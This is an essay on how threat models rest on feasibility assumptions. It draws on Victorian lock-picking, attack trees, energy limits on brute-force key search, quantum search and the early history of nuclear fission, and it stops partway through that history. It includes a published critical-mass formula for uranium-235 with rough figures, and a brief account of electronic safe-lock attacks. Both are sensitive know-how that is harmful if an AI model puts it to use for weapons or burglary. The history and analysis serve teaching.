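# Threat models when the limits of a technology are unknown: how impossible capabilities become easy, and what happens to defences

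## What is a feasibility assumption, and what does it do in a threat model?

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can and cannot do. Computer security engineers use the term most, but bankers, locksmiths and military planners do much the same thing without using it. Every threat model leaves some attacks out, often because its author believes that nobody could carry them out. That belief is fairly safe when a law of physics rules the attack out, but it may be little more than a guess when nobody has yet found the limits of the technology. People have built expensive defences on such guesses about locks, ciphers and atomic weapons, and lately about quantum computers and AI systems.

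A feasibility assumption is a premise in a threat model that some capability is out of the adversary's reach. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, introduces threat modelling with the example of a house. The owner lists the things worth protecting, such as jewellery and passports, and the adversaries who might take them, such as burglars and perhaps roommates or guests. The owner then asks what these people are capable of, how likely they are to try, and how much trouble it is worth taking to stop them. Suppose the owner decides to rely on a safe alone. That decision makes sense only if a burglar cannot open the safe during the hour or so that the house is empty. The owner may never have put this assumption into words, but if it is false, the safe mostly helps the burglar by keeping everything valuable in one place.

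Every threat model has to leave some attacks out. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises the engineers who write Internet standards, says a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. Nearly every system is vulnerable to an attacker with enough dedication and resources, so every design would fail under a model that excluded nothing. The paper's own model for the Internet assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the connection between two computers, but that the computers themselves have not been compromised. It makes the second assumption because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily difficult once one end is compromised. That reason concerns what defenders can do, not whether break-ins are possible. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell,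 2020) later re-examined the assumption. An author may leave an attack out because it cannot happen, or because little would help if it did. Only the claim that it cannot happen is a feasibility assumption, and a later reader may not know which reason applied if the model doesn't state it.

### Four grades of "cannot"

Someone who says that a burglar "cannot" open a safe may mean any of four things. The strongest claim is that a known law of nature forbids it. For example, conservation of energy means that burglars who melt a hole through a steel door must supply at least the energy needed to melt that much steel, whatever torch they use. But this limit applies only to melting, and a burglar could instead prise the door off its frame.

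A weaker claim is that the laws allow the attack but nobody knows a method. For sixty years, this was true of London's most famous lock. In 1790, according to Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Bramah* (2022), the inventor Joseph Bramah had a padlock with 18 sliding parts ready for his shop window, where a notice offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, a history of Victorian lock-picking contests, finds that for decades British experts seem to have believed there were only two ways to pick a lock. A thief could slip a hooked pick past the fixed guards inside, or take an impression of those guards through the keyhole and cut a key to match. Makers of the newer locks designed against both. Then in 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened Bramah's lock by keeping pressure on the bolt while he moved the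 sliding parts, one after another, until each reached its notch. It took him 51 hours, spread over 16 days. The method was new to the British trade, though Churchill notes that somebody had apparently tried it on a Bramah lock in 1817 and failed.

There are also attacks whose method is well known but impractical. Anyone can open a combination safe by trying every combination, but trying a million at ten seconds each takes about 116 days of nonstop work. The BBC's *Robot cracks open safe live on Def Con's stage* reported that, at the hacker conference in 2017, a team from SparkFun Electronics used a cheap robot to open a safe in about half an hour after cutting the million possibilities to 1,000.

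Finally, an attack may be within attackers' means but not have happened yet. Kohnfelder and Shostack, in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, point out that severe and even obvious flaws can go unnoticed for years because no attacker has bothered to look, and conclude that a clean record is hardly evidence of security. The lock in Bramah's window went unpicked for sixty years, but Churchill counts only one attempt before Hobbs's, by a mechanic who gave up after a week.

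People called the Bramah lock "unpickable", and they had a number to support the claim. *Bramah's 'Challenge Lock'*, an account of the episode, gives the odds of opening a 12-slider lock without its key as 1 in 479 million, and of a 13-slider lock as 1 in 6.2 billion. These figures match 12! and 13!, the number of ways to order 12 or 13 things. By the same reckoning, the 18 sliders of the lock in the window allow 18!, or about 6.4 quadrillion, arrangements. Such odds apply only to blind guessing, but the public took them for a limit on every method. Hobbs did not guess blindly. A picker who can settle one slider before moving to the next needs at most 18 tries for the first, 17 for the second and so on, for a total of 171. Each try was slow and delicate, which is why the work took 51 hours.

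Only a "cannot" that rests on a law of nature is this general. The others depend on what people know, what things cost and what anyone has tried, and any of these can change overnight. They also vary from person to person. For example, some makers of electronic safe locks built in their own reset codes. 404 Media's *Massively Popular Safe Locks Have Secret Backdoor Codes* reported a finding by US senator Ron Wyden that the Defense Department had banned such locks from government systems while deliberately keeping the codes' existence from the public. The department's threat model included the codes and an ordinary owner's did not, so the department rejected locks that the owner would consider sound.

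### Attack trees

Writing out the whole threat model shows how much depends on a single assumption. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised a way of doing this in *Attack Trees* (1999). The attacker's goal goes at the top, with the ways of reaching it underneath, and the analyst breaks each one down until the steps are simple enough to judge. Steps that are alternatives are joined by OR, and steps that are all required are joined by AND. The analyst then marks each step at the bottom of the tree possible or impossible. (In a 1996 patent application, Schneier had used "feasible" and "infeasible".) An OR step is possible if any step below it is possible, and an AND step is possible only if all of them are.

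Schneier's example is a safe, and a smaller version of it is enough here. The marks and prices are invented.

| Step | How it is reached | Marks at first | After one change | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the safe | Pick the lock OR cut the door OR learn the combination | impossible | possible | $30,000 |
| Pick the lock | end step | impossible | impossible | $30,000 |
| Cut the door | end step | impossible | impossible | $50,000 |
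| Learn the combination | Find it written down OR overhear it | impossible | possible | $60,000 |
| Find it written down | end step | impossible | impossible | $75,000 |
| Overhear it | Listen in AND get the owner to say it | impossible | possible | $60,000 |
| Listen in on the owner | end step | possible | possible | $20,000 |
| Get the owner to say it | end step | impossible | possible | $40,000 |

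Under the first set of marks, the attacker can listen in on the owner but cannot make the owner say the combination. Overhearing it requires both, so it is impossible. Nobody has written the combination down either, so the attacker has no way to learn it. Picking and cutting are also impossible, so all three routes to the top fail and nobody can open the safe.

Now suppose that a caller posing as the manufacturer's support desk can get the owner to read out the combination over the telephone. One of the five end steps changes from impossible to possible. This makes it possible to overhear the combination, therefore to learn it, and therefore to open the safe. The verdict on the whole safe has reversed, even though the steel and the lock have not changed.

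Changing one mark doesn't always change the verdict. If listening in had also been impossible, the telephone trick alone would have changed nothing, because that route would still have been blocked. But an OR is impossible only if every route below it fails, so the doubts about each route add up. An analyst who is 95 per cent sure of each of ten barriers on ten separate routes, with independent chances of being wrong, should be only about 60 per cent sure that the safe can't be opened.

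The direction of the mistake is also predictable. *How hard can it be?* (2024), a paper on the mathematics of attack trees, describes the trees as "coherent", meaning that giving the attacker an extra step never turns a successful attack into a failed one. So wrongly marking a step "impossible" can only make the safe look safer than it is, and wrongly marking one "possible" can only make it look less safe. An attack the analyst never thought of has the same effect as one wrongly marked "impossible". Schneier admits that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack, and he recommends giving the tree to someone else to add to, over several months if necessary.

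### One cheap route sets the price

Most real barriers are a matter of expense, so Schneier also assigns costs to the end steps. An OR step costs as much as its cheapest option, since the attacker will choose it, and an AND step costs the sum of its parts. In the table, overhearing the combination costs $20,000 plus $40,000, which is less than the $75,000 for finding it on paper, so learning the combination costs $60,000. Picking the lock is the cheapest way in, at $30,000, so that is the cost of opening the safe. Analysts run similar calculations for time, skill or the probability of success, as *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) records.

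If an owner fits a better lock, so that picking it costs $90,000, a burglar can still get into the safe for $50,000 by cutting the door. If the owner then thickens the door until cutting costs $200,000, the cheapest attack becomes eavesdropping, at $60,000. Schneier's own figures follow the same pattern. The cheapest attack on his safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest such attack still costs only $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats.

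*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) follows a thief trying to steal money from a bank account through several rounds of attack and defence. With no defences in place, the cheapest attack is at the cash machine and costs 90 units. If the defender spends 30 units to cover the keypad, the thief switches to online banking, which costs 150. If the defender then adds authentication by text message, the thief's best option is to return to the cash machine and use a camera to get round the covered keypad.

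So defenders raise the price of an attack slowly, one route at a time, but an attacker's discovery can lower it all at once. Suppose the safe in the table has an electronic keypad, and somebody finds a way to read the code out of it with $100 of equipment. Opening the safe now costs $100, and would still cost $100 if the owner made the door a metre thick.

Something close to this happened in 2025, when Omo and Rowley (2025), in the Def Con talk *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, described electronic safe locks made by SecuRam that kept their codes on the keypad, outside the safe. With a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the two researchers could open the locks in seconds, including models that the testing company UL had certified as high-security. Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, passes on Omo's account of another technique that needs no special hardware. SecuRam planned to update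 its locks by the end of that year but had no plans to patch the ones already sold, so those safes will stay easy to open unless their owners change the locks.

*QuADTool* (2024), a paper on software for analysing attack trees, notes that the figures on the end steps are uncertain, especially in security, and offers a way to carry their margins of error up to the top of the tree. This helps someone who is unsure whether drilling costs $40,000 or $60,000, but neither this method nor better numbers would account for a keypad attack that isn't in the tree.

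### Two ways of being wrong

People who write threat models can misjudge feasibility in either direction. Calling a feasible attack impossible leaves the way open to it, while defending against an impossible attack wastes money and attention. In *Security Coming of Age*, which looks back on 25 years in computer security, Zanero (2023) traces every real major security problem, and every overhyped one, to failures of threat modelling. As an example of hype, he notes that researchers like to show they can steer a car by remote control, but the only attackers ordinary drivers faced in 2023 were car thieves.

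The Victorian lock trade made both errors within fifteen years. Makers believed in unpickable locks until 1851, then hurried to patent defences against Hobbs, including revolving guards behind the keyhole and false notches to mislead the picker. But burglars were not picking good locks. Churchill reports that the safe-maker George Price made numerous enquiries in the 1850s and could not find a case. In 1865 a gang broke into a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London. They ignored the lock on the safe, hammered metal wedges into the frame and wrenched the door open. Price then went through 36 recent safe-breakings and found two that involved picking. Churchill thinks the contests had led makers to concentrate on locks and neglect the safes around them.

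Price's enquiries in the 1850s found that thieves were not picking even the older locks, of the kind that Hobbs had shown he could open. This counts against the explanation, roughly the one the *Standard* newspaper gave in 1865, that burglars left locks alone because the locks had become so good. Picking was possible in general, but it was out of reach for the adversary who mattered, a burglar with one night to work and plenty of wedges.

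The Cornhill gang showed in a single night that safe makers had neglected the door. No comparable event exposes a needless defence, because a lock that no burglar would have tried to pick stays unpicked, and its maker can keep advertising that fact. The known history of misjudged threats therefore probably includes too few needless defences.

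## What can known physical limits rule out?

A limit set by a law of nature appeals to planners because it covers machines that nobody has invented yet. In *Information is physical*, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer (1991) traces thermodynamics to a wish to find a limit on the performance of steam engines that would "anticipate all further inventions". The resulting limit applies to any engine, whenever it is built. An engine that takes in heat at 450 K (kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero) and gives off waste heat at 300 K can turn at most a third of the heat it takes in into work.

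An electric motor, however, can turn more than 90 per cent of the energy from its battery into motion, because the limit applies only to engines that run on heat. Similarly, the energy needed to melt a safe door constrains only burglars who melt it. So a planner who relies on a physical limit needs to know whether an adversary could build something the limit doesn't apply to.

### The energy cost of guessing a key

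The best-known attempt to base a defence on physical limits is in encryption. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷. A codebreaker who finds no flaw in the cipher has to try keys until one works, which cryptographers call brute force. Better computers need less time and energy for each try, so the defence depends on how far physics allows those amounts to fall.

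Landauer found a minimum energy for one part of computing, erasing memory. A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. But the laws of motion never turn two different states of a complete, isolated system into the same state, as Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. The difference has to survive outside the cell, normally as heat in the surroundings. Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), put this heat at around kT per bit, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The exact minimum for erasing one bit, known as Landauer's principle, is kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

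Bruce Schneier turned this into a ceiling on codebreaking in his 1996 textbook *Applied Cryptography*, and Schneier (2009), in *The Doghouse*, reprinted the passage to mock a product with a 49,152-bit key. He imagines an ideal computer that only counts through the keys and spends kT on each change of a bit. It runs at 3.2 K, his figure for the temperature of empty space. Anything colder would need a refrigerator, which would use up whatever energy the cold saved. (Real hardware has the same problem. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that flips for about five times the minimum energy, but only at −269°C, where refrigeration takes back much of the gain.)

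At 3.2 K, changing one bit takes 4.4 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.21 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough for 2.7 × 10⁵⁶ changes. That number lies between 2¹⁸⁷ (about 2.0 × 10⁵⁶) and 2¹⁸⁸ (about 3.9 × 10⁵⁶), so a year of sunlight could take a 187-bit counter through all its values, provided that the counter changes only one bit at each step. Each further bit doubles the energy needed, so 32 years of sunlight would be enough for a 192-bit counter.

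These figures need only small corrections. Schneier gives 219 bits for a supernova releasing 10⁴⁴ joules, but his own numbers imply 220. Using kT ln 2 and the modern value of 2.7 K for the temperature of space raises the Sun's yearly total from 187 bits to 188. Neither correction matters much for a 256-bit key. On these assumptions, counting through every 256-bit key would take the Sun's output for about 4 × 10²⁰ years, or the energy of some 50 billion supernovas.

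A longer key adds far more work for the codebreaker than for the defender. By Schneier's figures, the standard cipher AES runs only about 40 per cent slower with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit one, but the longer key multiplies the codebreaker's work by 2¹²⁸. No codebreaker could make up the difference by spending more, as long as the premises hold.

The same physics gives much less protection to a 128-bit key. Erasing 2¹²⁸ bits at room temperature takes at least about 10¹⁸ joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, which is a little under 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year. In reply to a reader in 2009, Schneier said that ordinary computers could not search 128-bit keys. He was surely right about any foreseeable computer, since real chips use far more than the minimum energy, but that judgement rests on cost and engineering rather than on Landauer's principle.

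### Three ways round the ceiling

Schneier's calculation assumes that the machine uses energy to change a bit for every key, that it tries the keys one by one, and that nobody can find the key without trying them. None of these assumptions is a law of nature, so his claim that the numbers "have nothing to do with the technology of the devices" goes too far.

Landauer had to give up the first assumption. According to Landauer (1994), *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, physicists in the 1950s supposed that every logical step must dissipate about kT of energy. In his 1961 paper he attributed the dissipation to discarding information instead, but he still assumed that computers had to discard some. Bennett published a way to avoid this in 1973, though Landauer took months to be persuaded. A machine can carry out any computation in reversible steps if it keeps a copy of the input. A codebreaking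 machine built this way would test a key, record whether it worked, and then run the test backwards until its working memory was blank again. It would erase nothing, and running it slowly enough could bring the energy lost per step arbitrarily close to zero.

The way around Schneier's limit was therefore already 23 years old when the textbook came out. Timothy May (1996) pointed to it on a mailing list that April, though he doubted that anyone could make it work. The cryptographer Ian Goldberg (2001), in *Re: septillion operations per second*, told another list that Schneier's explanation was wrong for this reason. Engineers have made only modest progress since then. In August 2025, a reversible test chip called Ice River used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving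 is useful for a data centre, but it is far too small to make trying 10⁷⁷ keys feasible.

Some philosophers of physics dispute the principle itself. John Earman and John Norton described an imaginary device that turns heat into work and then seems to return its memory to its starting state without any erasure. Bennett replies that the device's program splits into two branches and then rejoins, which loses the record of which branch ran. That loss is an erasure, and it uses as much work as the device gained.

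Quantum computers offer a way round the second assumption. They can hold all N possible keys at once, each with a number called an amplitude, whose square gives the probability of reading out that key. The right key starts with an amplitude of 1/√N. Each round of Lov Grover's 1996 search method raises this by up to about 2/√N, so it approaches 1 after roughly 0.79 × √N rounds. For a 256-bit key, √N is 2¹²⁸, which is why people often say that Grover's search halves a key's effective length.

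In *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, the physicist Ralf Riedinger (2026) works out what physics still forbids without these assumptions. A reversible machine must still obey a theorem linking speed to energy. To move between two fully distinct states in a time t, it needs an average energy of at least h/4t, where h is Planck's constant. Riedinger also derives a new bound for Grover's search, which requires the energy supplied multiplied by the running time to be at least about 2ⁿᐟ² × h/2π for an n-bit key. Putting Schneier's budget into both formulas shows how much the limits depend on the assumptions. In each row below, the codebreaker has one year to finish and can use the Sun's output for that year.

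| Machine | What limits it | Longest key it could search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer at 3.2 K | Energy lost with each bit change | 187 bits |
| Reversible computer | Energy needed to change state quickly | about 250 bits |
| Ideal quantum computer | Riedinger's bound on Grover's search | about 500 bits |

For a 256-bit key, Riedinger's minimum is about 36,000 joule-seconds, which a 65-megawatt power supply reaches in a few hundredths of a second. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't rule out one data centre finding the key almost at once. But Riedinger's minimum assumes an idealised machine that tests keys without any of the losses of real hardware, and nobody knows how to build one.

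The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, starts from plausible hardware and reaches the opposite conclusion, even for the shorter key. Grover's search must run its rounds one after another, and for AES-128 each round takes at least 232 operations in sequence. Valsorda allows a microsecond per operation, so a single machine would need about 100 million years. Adding machines helps far less than it does in an ordinary search, since 65,536 of them would cut the time by a factor of only 256. To finish in ten years, the attacker would need 140 trillion quantum circuits running without interruption.

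Riedinger and Valsorda disagree mainly about which assumptions a defender may make. Riedinger objects that any assumption about speed is a guess about technology. A machine with operations a thousand times faster would need a million times fewer circuits, about 140 million. Estimates based on known designs do change. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) describes how a better circuit for AES-128 cut the original estimate from NIST, the US standards agency, by a factor of about 8,000. Valsorda's margin is wide enough to absorb that kind of progress and is the better guide for someone choosing a key today, although it rests on a judgement about engineering rather than a law of nature.

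The third way around the limit is to avoid trying every key. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, or roughly as many as an 88-bit key allows. Puzzle-solvers can still break it with a pencil, because E is common in English and Q is rare. They work out the key one piece at a time, as Hobbs did with the Bramah lock. The energy bound doesn't rule out this attack, and neither does the proof that no quantum method can improve much on Grover's search, because both apply to searches in which a wrong guess gives no clue to the right key. Shor's quantum algorithm also avoids trying every key, by exploiting the mathematical structure of public-key ciphers. Nobody has found an attack on the full version of AES that is much faster than trying every key, but mathematicians have not proved that none exists.

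### Abbe's limit and Shannon's limit

Researchers in other fields have had longer to learn which limits last. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate two points closer together than about half the wavelength of the light. The exact distance is the wavelength divided by 2 n sin θ, where n measures how strongly the material under the lens bends light and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. For visible light and a good lens, this is about 200 nanometres. Most viruses and all single proteins are smaller than that. The blur comes from the wave nature of light, so better glass could not remove it.

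Eric Betzig, Stefan Hell and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for getting round this limit with fluorescent molecules, which glow when light of the right colour strikes them. Hell's method lights up a small spot, then uses a second, ring-shaped beam to switch off every molecule except those near the centre. The remaining glow must come from a region much smaller than the spot, and the microscope builds a picture by scanning that region across the sample. Betzig's method, which drew on Moerner's work with single molecules, switches on a few scattered molecules at a time. Each still appears as a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can find the middle of an isolated blur to within 10 or 20 nanometres. After thousands of rounds, the recorded positions add up to a sharp image.

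Light diffracts exactly as Abbe described in both methods, but his limit concerns neighbouring points that shine at the same time. For more than a century every known method met that condition, so it seemed to be part of using a microscope and was hard to notice as a premise.

Claude Shannon's limit on communication has held up better. In 1948 Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate, its capacity, at which it can carry information with as few errors as the user likes. For a common kind of noise, the capacity in bits per second is W log₂(1 + P/N), where W is the width of the frequency range, P is the signal power and N is the noise power. A telephone line with a range 3,000 hertz wide and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon also proved that codes approaching the capacity exist, but his proof gave no practical way to construct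 and decode them.

For decades engineers fell well short of Shannon's limit. Many came to treat a lower figure, called the cutoff rate, as the practical ceiling, because the decoding methods they knew became unmanageable above it. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, in which two simple decoders exchange estimates until they agree. These codes needed only about 17 per cent more signal power than Shannon's minimum, compared with roughly 75 per cent more at the cutoff rate. They exceeded the ceiling that engineers had inferred from 45 years of difficulty, but the limit Shannon proved still holds.

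Even Shannon's limit holds only for a given channel. Broadband engineers later sent millions of bits per second down the same copper telephone wires by using frequencies far above those of the voice. Landauer complains that people stretched Shannon's formula into a rule that sending a bit must lose at least kT ln 2 of energy. Shannon never claimed this, and Landauer found counterexamples in which a bit travels slowly and loses almost no energy.

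### What a bird proves

Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. One working example refutes any claim that a law of nature forbids a thing, but it proves only what it demonstrates. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms, so they did not show whether a machine could lift a person, and they were little help in building an engine.

Failing to find a method does not prove that none exists. Landauer gives an example from the physics of measurement. Leon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor each analysed how an observer could see a single molecule by bouncing light off it, and found that this required a certain amount of energy. For years physicists took that amount as the minimum for any measurement. Landauer asks why anyone should believe that a proposed method is the best possible, and this one turned out not to be. He had made a similar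 mistake himself. The early designs for reversible computers were all mechanical or chemical, and he looked for a deep reason why none was electrical until Konstantin Likharev designed one that was.

Schneier applies the same reasoning to ciphers. Anybody can invent a cipher that they cannot break, so a designer's failure to break their own cipher is almost no evidence that it is secure. Failure by many skilled people who have broken similar ciphers is stronger evidence, because they would probably have found an easy attack if there were one. This is the main reason to trust AES. But it only supports a prediction about what people will discover, and no amount of searching will produce a number like Shannon's.

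### When a limit can carry a defence

A defence can rely on a physical limit when the adversary cannot choose whether the limit's assumptions hold. Schneier's bound fails this test on its own, because whoever designs the computer chooses whether it erases bits. The speed of light is more reliable because an adversary cannot avoid it. For example, thieves can steal a car with a keyless lock by relaying radio signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house. A car can defend itself by sending the key a random question and timing the answer. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a reply that arrives within 20 nanoseconds must have come from less than three metres away, whatever equipment the thief has. But if the car allows the real key a microsecond to work out its answer, a thief with a faster processor could use the time saved to relay the signal from up to 150 metres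 away. The designer can prevent this by keeping the allowance very short.

The size of the defender's margin also matters. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit using 78 per cent of Landauer's minimum energy. Their memory was a tiny vibrating lever, with left and right standing for 0 and 1. A controller switched the force on the lever slightly late each time it crossed the middle, which drew energy out and in effect cooled it. This didn't break the second law of thermodynamics, because the controller had to remember which side the lever came from, and handling that information takes energy too. But even if a codebreaker could save 22 per cent of the energy on every step without using more elsewhere, Schneier's ceiling would rise by only about a third of a bit. A defender with dozens of bits to spare can ignore any trick that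 saves a fixed percentage, but should worry about those that change how the energy needed grows with the length of the key, as Grover's search does.

A physical limit can also show that a defence is unnecessary, which experience seldom does. Riedinger imagines a quantum codebreaker who converts all the matter within the cosmic horizon into energy and keeps searching until stars stop forming. Even that codebreaker could not be sure of finding a key longer than about 830 bits. The other 48,000 or so bits of the key that Schneier mocked therefore add no protection against such a search. Extra length can still help if someone finds a weakness in the cipher, which is partly why Schneier recommends 256-bit keys. Valsorda replies that replacing sound 128-bit keys would take engineers away from the public-key systems that quantum computers do threaten.

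## How does an apparently impossible capability become easy?

In 1933 physicists knew of no law of nature that ruled out an atomic bomb. They knew that atomic nuclei held enormous energy, but every method they had of releasing it used far more than it yielded. By the summer of 1941 a committee advising the British government had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Most of the arguments against a bomb had been correct, and still are, but physicists got round them by changing the conditions that the arguments assumed.

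### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of power from transforming atoms were "the merest moonshine", according to *Nature*'s summary. The remark became a famous example of expert error, later used by Arthur C. Clarke, but Rutherford had good grounds for it. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 70 times the energy of the proton that caused it. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so at 250,000 volts only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. The beam therefore used more than ten million times as much energy as the splitting released.

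Reports differ on how broad Rutherford meant his warning to be. In a newspaper version reprinted in *Ernest Rutherford*, an online collection of quotations, he ruled out getting practical energy "in this way" and added that the knowledge might be useful some day. In a broader version, given in a footnote to Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*, he thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The narrow claim has held up, since nobody has built a power station that fires protons at lithium. The poor performance of one machine could not support the broad claim, which also covered methods that nobody had thought of yet.

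Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. As he told it, he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way to do without the machine. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the four could release eight. After 80 doublings there would be enough neutrons to split every atom in about half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard called this a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

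Leo Szilard did not know of an element that would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed able to break apart only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He then wanted to test all 92 elements, but no physicist he approached was enthusiastic. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he could not make the process work.

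That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up evidence that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus must be splitting in two, and Frisch named the process fission. When he told Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. Frisch and Wheeler describe in *The Discovery of Fission* how one of Meitner's colleagues missed it because he had covered his uranium with foil thick enough to stop the fragments.

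Szilard cancelled his letter to the Admiralty and, with the physicist Isidor Rabi, went to see Enrico Fermi, who had pioneered the neutron experiments on uranium. Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction had been "Nuts!" He now explained that there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn tested for the neutrons, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with borrowed money, and found them in one afternoon.

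A single result cannot show that ten per cent was a bad estimate. Szilard and Fermi disagreed mainly about how to act on such a chance. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions, such as keeping the results out of the journals. Someone writing a threat model faces the same choice whenever an attack is unlikely but would be disastrous. Marking the attack "impossible" drops its small probability from the rest of the analysis.

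### How critical mass works

Finding that fission releases neutrons did not prove that a bomb was possible. A chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, releases about 2.6 neutrons per fission. Nuclei absorb some of these without splitting, and others escape through the uranium's surface.

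A larger ball of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The number it produces grows with its volume, the cube of its radius, while the surface they escape through grows only with the square. At one size, production exactly balances loss, and the mass of a ball that size is the critical mass. The number of neutrons dwindles in a smaller ball and multiplies in a larger one.

The critical radius is proportional to the mean free path, which is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions. Physicists treat each nucleus as a target whose area, called its cross-section, is measured in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). If a cubic centimetre contains n nuclei, each with cross-section σ, the mean free path is 1/(nσ).

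If all the cross-sections are half as large as expected, the critical radius doubles and the critical mass is eight times as large. Halving the density also doubles the radius, but the mass is only four times as large because each cubic centimetre weighs half as much. The critical mass is proportional to 1/(ρ²σ³), where ρ is the density and σ is the cross-section.

A more exact formula, which Hans Bethe presented at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in April 1943, uses two distances. One, λ_F, is the average distance a neutron travels before causing a fission. The other, λ_T, is roughly the distance it travels before any collision that absorbs it or turns it well off course. If each fission releases ν neutrons, the critical radius is

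r = (π/√3) × √(λ_F λ_T / (ν − 1)) ÷ (1 + 0.9(ν − 1)λ_T/λ_F)

*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) checks this formula against modern measurements. For uranium-235, λ_F is about 17 centimetres, λ_T about 4 centimetres and ν about 2.6, which gives a critical mass of 55 kilograms. The best computer simulations give 46 kilograms, a ball about 17 centimetres across.

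### Tonnes of ordinary uranium

The first estimates were far larger because they were for natural uranium, which is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which splits only when a fast neutron hits it. Most collisions slow the neutron down instead, and uranium-238 then tends to absorb it.

In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a critical mass of about 40 tonnes for uranium oxide, or 12 tonnes inside a shell that reflected neutrons back (Reed, *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*). Rudolf Peierls, a German physicist at the University of Birmingham, improved on Perrin's method that summer. He later recalled that the answer was of the order of tonnes, and that his paper therefore seemed to have nothing to do with weapons. The paper itself gives only formulas, because Peierls had no reliable cross-sections to put into them (Reed,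 *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*).

Even Perrin's estimate of 40 tonnes was too optimistic, because he had assumed too many neutrons per fission. No amount of ordinary uranium will explode. Reactors can run on it if graphite or heavy water slows the neutrons, but a chain reaction of slow neutrons grows too gradually for a bomb.

Early in 1939, Bohr worked out that the rare uranium-235 was responsible for fission by slow neutrons, so he could see that a bomb would need it. He thought nobody could supply it, because it behaves almost identically to the common form, or isotope, of uranium in chemical reactions and differs from it in weight by little more than 1 per cent. At a meeting in Princeton that April, Bohr and four colleagues concluded that a bomb was not practical, and Bohr remarked that making one would take the entire efforts of a country.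 The British scientist Henry Tizard, who advised on air defence, put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Frisch was also in Birmingham when the war began. As an enemy alien, he was barred from the university's secret radar work, so he had time to work on uranium. That winter he wrote a review for the Chemical Society that dismissed the idea of a uranium bomb, relying on Bohr's point about uranium-238. Around February 1940, he asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235 (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*).

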